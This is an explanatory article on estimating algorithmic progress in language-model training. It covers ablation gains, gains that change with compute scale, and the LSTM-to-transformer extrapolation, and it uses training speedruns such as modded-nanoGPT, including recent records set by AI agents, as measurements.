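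Even those two results are uncertain, because the correction treats the noise level as known, although it was estimated from only three baseline runs. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 raises it to 0.10, which is no longer significant.

The estimated effect of removing an innovation also depends on the performance measure. Replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score from 48% to 32%, so looking at loss alone would have made the setback seem fairly small.

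### What the list leaves out

Multiplying ablation gains omits every innovation that nobody tested. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives the example of methods that make long contexts practical, which he considers very important but can't quantify. Small experiments are likely to miss them. The models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* read only 128 tokens at a time, but rotary encoding was developed partly to handle longer texts.

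Some changes make a training run possible instead of reducing the compute it needs. If a model fails to train without a component, no amount of compute gives the old version the same loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. A change can also make training fail at a larger scale. HybridNorm passed the test at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A list based on the smaller models would have included a gain that disappears in larger ones, at least with those settings.

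Better data and tokenizers are missing from loss-based ablations for a different reason: changing either one can make the losses incomparable. Researchers therefore fill these gaps with estimates from other papers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines its own joint gain with three such estimates:

7.9 × 2 (mixture of experts) × 3 (data) × 1.6 (tokenizers) ≈ 76

All three borrowed factors are rough:

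- **Mixture of experts.** This design has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The comparisons that the paper surveys range from well below 2 to 3. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7 to 11, but the 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differed in much else besides.
- **Data.** Most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in one large comparison, but the makers of the newest dataset in it claimed a gain of 10.
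- **Tokenizers.** The source reports that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. Byrnes suspects that this figure comes from using a tokenizer built for English on text in many languages, which few developers would do.

Multiplying the 7.9 by 1.5 to 3 for mixture of experts, 3 to 10 for data and 1 to 1.68 for tokenizers gives a total of about 36 to 400. The joint tests are still a reason to doubt that the factors multiply. The total also combines gains from very different scales, since the 7.9 comes from tiny models and the data comparison used budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

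The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated is about 290 times the total of 76. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the gap to gains that grow with compute.

Estimates for a single component also vary. Published gains for rotary encoding include 1.1 to 1.3 from the research group EleutherAI, 1.44 from the 3.6-million-parameter ablation, and 1.35 and 1.87 from the two sizes of GPT-2. Sanderson and colleagues derived a gain of 1.7 from the original rotary paper by comparing two models with similar scores but different parameter counts.

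### From a list of gains to a rate

A list of gains can be converted to an annual rate only after the analyst dates each innovation. Spread evenly over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, a 76-fold gain is a factor of 1.48 a year, and the 7.9-fold gain alone is 1.21 a year. Spread over 2017 to 2023, the gain from the four transformer components is a factor of 1.05 a year using the joint gain of 1.33, 1.18 using 2.7, and 1.24 using the product, 3.55.

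The date to assign an innovation depends on the kind of progress being measured. Its publication date shows when it became available, while its first use in a leading model shows when it affected the frontier. To measure average efficiency, the analyst needs the share of developers using it each year. If an innovation that doubles efficiency goes from 10% to 60% of new models in a year, it raises their geometric mean efficiency by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

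An innovation may be proposed, applied and widely adopted many years apart. Researchers proposed the basic idea of mixture of experts in 1991 and applied it to large language models in 2017, but DeepSeek-V3, which uses it, appeared only in 2024. An estimate for 2018 to 2023 excludes the method if it is dated to 2017. Dating it to when a developer adopted it within that period would multiply the estimated progress by 2, or by about 1.15 a year.

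Judgement about which innovations to include can matter just as much. Byrnes first guessed that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, came to a factor of 3 to 5. After comments from readers, he raised this to about 10, including a factor of 2 for tricks missing from the published ablations. Over eight years, the revision raises the annual factor from 1.15–1.22 to about 1.33.

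## Testing whether gains change with scale

The 76-fold total built from small ablations and the 22,000-fold statistical estimate could both be roughly right if some methods save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Testing this requires runs at several compute budgets and a formula that lets the gain vary with compute.

### Replacing the multiplier with a function

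Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain when the new method trains with compute C. The old method needs f(C) × C to reach the same loss. Suppose each method follows its own power law, with the same irreducible loss E:

L_old = E + K_old/C^γ_old

L_new = E + K_new/C^γ_new

Setting the old method's loss at compute f(C) × C equal to the new method's loss at C removes E and gives

f(C) = (K_old/K_new)^(1/γ_old) × C^δ, with δ = γ_new/γ_old − 1

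If the exponents are equal, δ is zero and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of compute.

In a hypothetical example, the old exponent is 0.08 and the new one is 0.10, so δ is 0.25. The gain is 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| New method's compute (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁸ | 16 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
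| 10²⁰ | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² | 158 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁴ | 500 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

An analyst who reports a gain of 50 at 10²⁰ FLOP should say that 10²⁰ FLOP is the new method's compute, because the old method's is 50 times higher.

Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps at small budgets but hurts at large enough ones. If the old method levels off at a loss that the new one can beat, f(C) is undefined.

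### The LSTM and transformer runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers and LSTMs trained at widths from 32 to 256 units. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the wider ones were also deeper. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and a single layer, which had worked better than two layers at the largest and smallest sizes.

The researchers trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each design, testing four or more sizes and using the trend to set the rate for the others. The transformer runs reached between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷.

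The researchers then took the lowest loss at each budget, subtracted a fixed irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points at or above 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM applies at a loss of 5.3. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the modern transformer.

Other changes showed no such pattern. The modern transformer and the Retro Transformer had nearly the same exponent. The gap between the Adam and SGD optimisers also stayed roughly constant.

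### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

A second gain that depends on scale comes from dividing compute (C) differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and tokens in proportion to C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at about C^0.5. Under the older rule, networks become increasingly too big for their training data as compute grows.

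The corrected Chinchilla constants show roughly how much efficiency is lost by following Kaplan's rule. The table assumes that the rule gives the best split between model size and training data at one compute budget.

| Budget under Kaplan's rule, relative to that point | Gain from switching to the best split |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1.4 |
| Equal | 1 |
| 100 times | 1.4 |
| 10,000 times | 3.8 |
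| 1,000,000 times | 16 |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives its own formula and finds the same shape. The gap narrows and then widens, staying below 10 for most budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP. This gain is not a simple power of compute, so an analyst who fitted a single δ to it would get a different value in each compute range.

### Extrapolating to 2023 budgets

The researchers extended both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023.

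| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352 |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Gains treated as constant, including mixture of experts | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The first version of the paper reported larger gains of 725 from LSTM to transformer and 6,930 overall.

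A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 is a factor of about 2.1 a year. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data and tokenizers would account for most of that gap if they contributed the factors of 3 and 1.6 that the researchers took from other papers. This near match only weakly supports that explanation, because the 22,000 figure is so uncertain.

The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP comes from a trend through notable models, but the largest runs used far more compute. Chinchilla used about 45 times that budget in 2022. By the same extrapolation, the gain for the largest models of 2023 would be well above 3,360.

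### How compute growth can look like invention

In the invented case with δ = 0.25, suppose a developer adopts the new method and never changes it. If its training compute grows fourfold a year, its gain over the old method is multiplied by 4^0.25 each year, an increase of 41%. After ten years the gain is 32 times as large, even with no further discoveries.

An analyst who fits one shared exponent to both methods can easily mistake the widening gap between them for a steady flow of new methods. But the estimated progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

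Forethought illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the paper's first version, for 2017 to 2025. The gain over an LSTM reaches 21,400-fold (doubling about every 7 months) when compute follows its actual path, but only 155-fold (doubling about every 13 months) when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The paper's estimates for the four later transformer components and mixture of experts multiply to about 2.7, which over the same eight years is a doubling time of more than five years.

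### Dependence on the reference method

The choice of reference method can determine whether an estimate shows rapid progress or none. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

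Both figures describe the same models. The LSTM falls further behind as compute budgets rise, while the dense transformer keeps pace. With compute growing about fourfold a year, the 63% figure corresponds to a δ of about 0.35 against the LSTM, while δ is zero against the dense transformer.

The choice of reference therefore has to suit the question. An LSTM is the right reference for estimating how much a 2012 developer would have had to spend to match a recent model. But rapid growth measured against an LSTM is not evidence that next year's methods will beat this year's, so a developer trying to predict that needs a current transformer as the reference.

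The 0% figure also assumes that the gain from mixture of experts is the same at every scale, which Forethought disputes. It cites estimates of a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP from one paper and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from another, and reports that the gain rises with compute in both papers. For example, if the gain over a dense transformer rose from twofold at 10¹⁹ FLOP to sevenfold at 10²² FLOP, and compute grew fourfold a year, the gain would grow by about 29% a year. The two cited estimates disagree too much to settle the rate, since the larger gain is at a hundredth of the compute.

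The researchers accept that gains from newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on scale, but say these methods fall outside the period they studied. They leave a dedicated experiment to future work.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Experiments show that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with scale, at least for very small models. The estimated gain at 2023 budgets is much less certain. The LSTM fit starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM runs end before 10¹⁷, so the exponent is estimated from less than one order of magnitude of compute. At the estimated gain of 3,360, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 model. This estimate assumes that the fitted curve holds for more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

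Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain over such a distance. In the invented case, changing the old exponent from 0.080 to 0.077 raises the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP from 500 to about 1,200, while changing it to 0.083 lowers the gain to about 220. The researchers varied the gap between the exponents to test their own result, and got gains from 485 to 35,860.

Fixing the irreducible loss at 1.9 adds uncertainty that a standard error for the exponents would not include. The fitted exponents depend on this value, and the runs' losses stayed too far above it to provide a good check. The formula also uses the same irreducible loss for both designs, although an LSTM may level off at a higher loss because it makes less use of distant text.

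Poor tuning can also create a false difference in exponents if the error it causes grows with model size. The reported exponent for the transformer is 0.094, which with a δ of 0.35 implies about 0.07 for the LSTM. If poor settings raised the reducible loss of only the larger LSTMs by 5%, those models would appear to need 1.05^(1/0.07), or about two, times as much compute. The measured gap of 29 should then be about 14, and half of the apparent widening on a logarithmic scale would disappear.

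The researchers reply that their transformer exponent falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by an earlier study with the same tokenizer. This supports only the transformer curve, and they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size could find better LSTM settings and even change the scaling relationship.

The exponent estimated from small LSTMs may also differ from that of much larger ones, because the balance between embedding and recurrent parameters changes greatly with width. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embedding table of the LSTM that is 64 units wide holds about 3.2 million of its 3.3 million parameters. The table grows in proportion to the width, while the recurrent part grows with the square of the width.

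A comparison at intermediate scale suggests the extrapolation may be too steep. The first version estimated that switching from an LSTM to a transformer gave a gain of about 91 at 2017 compute budgets, which were roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the same trend. According to the paper, Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of only 20 to 50 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training an LSTM and a transformer at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP would test the extrapolation much better than any reanalysis of the existing runs.

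### How the result has been interpreted

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026 about the first version, finds the explanation plausible but not "a slam-dunk argument". He thinks scale dependence and better data both matter. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. He adds that the amount of scale dependence may change with scale, and that better data could also make the curve steeper.

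Cunningham and colleagues go further and call the evidence conclusive that past progress was largely biased towards large scales. Given how narrow the LSTM range is, Ho's caution seems better justified. They do, however, make the consequences clear with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, C) × C

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. If A is 100 and C is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Raising C to 100 while A stays at 100 gives a capability of 10,000. An analyst who assumed that capability equals A × C would wrongly infer that A had risen from 10 to 100.

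They also suggest that the causation may run the other way. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute. With fixed compute budgets, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might have found better methods for small runs instead. Economists call this directed technical change. If this is right, the 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP was achieved while developers were concentrating on larger runs, and could understate what they would have achieved under a lasting limit on compute.

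More compute can also make a good method easier to recognise. Forethought points out that a badly implemented transformer would still clearly beat an LSTM at today's budgets, because losing most of a 1,000-fold gain leaves a large advantage. At small budgets, the same mistakes could hide the gain completely.

### Testing for scale dependence in published models

Analysts can look for the same effect in capability scores by letting the compute slope change over time:

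S = c + k ln C + bt + dt ln(C/C₀)

C₀ is a reference level of compute, t is in years, and d is the annual change in the slope. At t = 0, the annual factor at compute C is e^((b + d ln(C/C₀))/k). If k is 0.2, b is 0.3 and d is 0.02, the annual factor is 4.5 at C₀, 7.1 at 100 times C₀ and 2.8 at a hundredth of C₀.

Ho, Denain and colleagues discuss this possibility for their capability index, but their main estimate assumes that d is zero. Testing that assumption requires direct evidence of how much capabilities have risen at both small and large fixed budgets, and they left that to future work. Mertens and colleagues allowed the slope to change, but their estimate was too imprecise to settle the question.

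### Reporting a rate

When gains depend on scale, a rate needs three labels:

1. **The reference method.** Give its design, its allocation of compute between parameters and data, and how it was tuned.
2. **The compute level.** Say whether it is the new method's compute or the old one's, and which budgets the runs covered.
3. **The path of compute over time.** Say whether compute stays fixed or grows, and by how much a year.

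For a gain that follows a power of compute, the path enters through a simple formula:

annual growth of the gain = m × h^δ

Here m is the annual factor from new methods at fixed compute, and h is the annual growth factor of compute. Suppose m is 1.1 and δ is 0.35. The gain then grows each year by a factor of 1.79 if compute quadruples, 1.40 if it doubles, and 1.10 if it stays fixed. An analyst who applied the 1.79 from a period of fourfold growth to a period of fixed compute would overstate the gain after five years by a factor of about 11.

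## Using training speedruns as measurements

A training speedrun is a race to train a model to a set level of performance. The organiser usually also fixes the hardware and the data, and publishes the code for each record. Each record is in effect a small retraining experiment that anyone can rerun.

Speedruns fix the training data and hardware, so their record times exclude gains from better training text and newer chips. Every entry reaches the same target loss, so there is no need to convert differences in loss into compute. But record times still include gains from using the chips more efficiently, which shorten training without reducing the FLOP used.

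If the record falls from T₀ to T₁ over y years, then

annual factor = (T₀/T₁)^(1/y)

An analyst can also fit a line to the logarithm of every record time, as in the fixed-score method, but neither version can detect a decline.

### The modded-nanoGPT contest

The best-known speedrun for language models is *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), which uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. Its target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens.

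Under the rules of February 2025, contestants could change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens and some compiler settings. They also had to submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss was 3.28 or lower. Final loss varies with the random seed, so without this rule a contestant could repeat a run that was slightly too short until one seed happened to reach 3.28. The rule gives less protection when people try many recipes. If 1,000 recipes each had a true average of exactly 3.28, about ten would pass by chance.

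The recorded time excludes compilation, which takes about five minutes the first time. One compiler setting saved about 3 seconds of timed training but added 25 minutes of untimed compilation, and the organisers banned it after the 21st record. The ban and a change to the warm-up raised that record from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, or by 3.8 seconds, with no change in the training method. To avoid counting such changes, an analyst can compare only times recorded under the same rules and multiply the resulting ratios.

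*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) puts the record at 39.9 seconds as of late October 2026 and claims to have cut it to 6.7. Brunborg's method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This would be a sixfold gain, compared with 5.4-fold for all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. The claim comes from Brunborg's own website, so it is best treated as provisional. Small timing rules also matter much more at 6.7 seconds, since another 3.8 seconds would lengthen the run by more than half.

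It is also unclear whether such a model should count at all. Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up text while running. Without Brunborg's run, the contest shows a 68-fold speed-up in 2.4 years, or 5.7-fold a year. Including it raises the total to about 400-fold, or 12-fold a year.

### Where the speed-up came from

For a fixed set of chips, the speed-up has three factors:

speed-up in time = reduction in tokens × reduction in operations per token × gain in execution speed

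Execution speed here means operations per second. By February 2025, the record run took 3 minutes and used 0.73 billion tokens. Training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens 13.7-fold, so the other two factors combined account for only a 1.1-fold speed-up.

The split between those two is less certain, but operations per token probably changed little. The contestants had added large embedding tables to the model, but looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic. If so, the FLOP needed to reach the target fell about 14-fold, from 7.4 × 10¹⁸ to 5.4 × 10¹⁷.

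Individual records show more variety. The last column of the table is an inference from Jordan's and Brunborg's short descriptions of each change.

| Change | Record before and after | Speed-up | Likely main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 min | 1.43 | Fewer tokens |
| Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 min | 1.26 | Fewer tokens |
| Muon's extra work shared among the chips | 15.2 to 13.1 min | 1.16 | Faster execution |
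| New version of the PyTorch library | 13.1 to 12.0 min | 1.09 | Faster execution |
| Context lengthened from 1,024 to about 64,000 tokens, with new attention code | 7.2 to 5.03 min | 1.43 | Several |
| One layer removed | 163.9 to 163.0 s | 1.01 | Fewer operations per token |

Muon is an optimiser that Jordan and other contestants developed. Jordan credits it with about 1.5 times better sample efficiency than Adam, but the record that introduced it was only 1.26 times as fast as the one before. Splitting Muon's calculations among the eight chips later gave another factor of 1.16. (A record between these two, which improved Muon further, added a factor of 1.12.) Together, 1.26 and 1.16 multiply to 1.46, so the first speedup may have fallen short of 1.5 largely because of the time Muon's own calculations took. This helps explain why faster execution contributed so little overall, since some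 of the engineering went into recovering time that other improvements had added.

The context-length record saved training time partly by making the test more favourable. The rules let contestants evaluate the model at any sequence length, and a longer context usually lowers the loss. Some later records also widened the attention window for the final test.

For later records, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the seconds saved by each change, which add up to 19 seconds for machine learning changes and 9 for engineering changes. The largest estimated machine learning savings are 4 seconds each, from batch sizes that differ across the model and an attention window that changes during training. The largest for engineering is 3 seconds, from a newer version of FlashAttention. These two groups don't match the distinction between using fewer FLOP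 and executing them faster. For example, wider use of 16-bit numbers is listed under machine learning, though it speeds up arithmetic without reducing it.

The fixed token stream also rules out some real savings in FLOP. In January 2025, a contestant used a different tokenizer to reach the target in 2.77 minutes, compared with the official record of 2.99 minutes at the time. The new tokenizer nearly halved the vocabulary while keeping the same number of bytes per token, so the model did less arithmetic for each token. Jordan lists the run as notable but outside the rules.

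### Why the rate changes so much

The annual factor depends heavily on the period chosen.

| Period | Record at start and end | Speed-up | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 min | 15.3 | 61 |
| February 2025 to June 2026 | 179.8 to 77.3 s | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| June to October 2026, without Brunborg's run | 77.3 to 39.9 s | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| June to October 2026, with Brunborg's run | 77.3 to 6.7 s | 11.5 | about 620 |

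The first rate is so high mainly because the contest began with an old recipe, so the first contestants could add years of published improvements within months. For example, rotary encoding was already standard, and capping the model's output values came from Google's Gemma 2. A 68-fold gain spread over the 7.7 years since GPT-2 is only 1.7-fold a year. That figure is still a rough estimate, because Karpathy's baseline already used modern software and training text.

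Gains from fitting code to a particular machine also run out. Byrnes guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such work could make a careless first version 20 times faster, but could make a version that people had already worked on for many months perhaps 3 times faster.

Effort also varies over time. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024, and then five records in two weeks cut the time from 31.4 to 12 minutes. This is more likely because people started paying attention than because the field made several months' progress in two weeks. An analyst could adjust for this by plotting records against the number of experiments instead of the date, but contestants rarely publish their failed experiments.

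Every contestant also tunes to the same target loss of 3.28 on the same 10.5 million test tokens. After dozens of records, some of the chosen settings will work better for that text and that stopping point than for others. To see how much this could matter, compare Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from newer general-purpose recipes with the speedrun's gain in FLOP over GPT-2, which was already about 14-fold in February 2025, at similar budgets. The two comparisons differ in other ways, including Patel and Han's use of test scores instead of loss. But we should expect a recipe tuned to reach one loss on one machine to beat a recipe designed for much larger models.

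### Contests that hold other things fixed

Other contests deal with some of these problems by changing what contestants may adjust.

Jordan's speedruns on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, have the same basic design but take only seconds on one chip, so a contestant can repeat a run many times and detect very small gains. However, their networks and data resemble those of a commercial model even less than modded-nanoGPT's do.

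In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the MLCommons consortium, companies train specified models to a set quality on different kinds and numbers of chips and submit their times. Falling times are useful to computer buyers, but an analyst measuring software progress has to divide out the number and speed of the chips. The remaining improvement comes mostly from running the training computation more efficiently.

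AlgoPerf, also from MLCommons, is closer to a controlled test of optimisers. It fixes the hardware and the models, and contestants supply only the training algorithm. The organisers time it on several tasks, including altered versions that contestants haven't seen, which reduces the benefit of tuning to a single target. One set of rules allows a limited number of tuning trials, and the other requires the algorithm to tune itself within the timed run. AlgoPerf can therefore reveal an optimiser that works only after long tuning, but it doesn't measure gains from new architectures.

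Karpathy's nanochat leaderboard uses a downstream target, GPT-2's test score, and contestants can improve the training data as well as the recipe. The three-hour run that Byrnes discusses used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, whereas GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit. Because the data can change, nanochat is a better guide than a fixed-data speedrun to the total cost of a capability, but a worse guide to how much algorithms alone contribute.

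In the speedrun organised by Marin, an open-model project that began at Stanford, contestants choose their own compute budget and report the loss they reach. Entries at several budgets can trace a curve of loss against compute, which analysts need to tell whether a gain changes with scale.

The NanoGPT Slowrun fixes a small amount of training text and ranks entries by loss. Its tracks range from 15 minutes on eight H100s to almost unlimited compute, so contestants can go through the text many times or train large models on it. A drop in the record loss is evidence of data-augmenting progress, even if achieving it takes more compute.

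### Whether the gains reach larger models

The most direct test of whether modded-nanoGPT's speed-up carries over to larger models comes from Jordan, who scaled the version of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters. The scaled-up version matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's baseline at that size cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the speed-up by that date was between 3.4 and 3.8, depending on which of that day's two records the version includes. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the gain carried over to a model 12 times as large.

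That is encouraging, but it covers only one early version and one test. Jordan expects some of the techniques not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. His example is the cap on output values, which is surprising because the technique came from Gemma 2, whose models are far larger than any in the contest, so the scale at which a technique was first used is apparently a poor guide to where it helps.

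Muon is the speedrun technique that has spread most widely beyond speedruns. Many of its details came from the CIFAR-10 speedruns, so it carried over from image recognition to language. Developers have since used versions of it to train very large models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how much compute it saves. The saving may shrink as models grow, since the best optimisers in Wen and colleagues' controlled comparison, including Muon, lost most of their advantage over AdamW in larger models.

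A speedrun gain is therefore a reason to test a method at larger scale, but it can't replace that test. Multiplying a frontier developer's compute by a 68-fold speed-up would be a serious mistake.

### Records set by AI agents

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by Zhao, Magka and colleagues, tested AI agents on 19 tasks built from modded-nanoGPT records. An agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement in the next, sometimes with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

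By June 2026, an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the main record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post listed by Backlist (2026).

A separate track for optimisers fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked on this track for about two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 chip-hours, to save 2% of the steps. At an average of 1.4 chip-hours a run, it would take about 500,000 further runs for the savings to equal the compute used in the search.

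The agents were good at tuning and at combining known methods. When the researchers required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline, and their later records relied on ideas people published during the contest. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing the harmful ones and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, so a component's presence in a record isn't evidence that it contributes.

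Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment on the same track, with 153 runs by 18 AI models. In the results published as *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best agent, using Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after more than a week, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply that the starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so people had cut their record by 13% since the spring comparison.

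Agents make the date an even worse measure of effort, because a company can now run months' worth of experiments in a few days. If records start to fall faster, it may be because companies are running more experiments, even if each experiment finds no more than before. But agents also keep logs, which human contestants seldom do, so an analyst can measure how quickly the returns to searching diminish. Fable 5, for example, saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the rest of its run.
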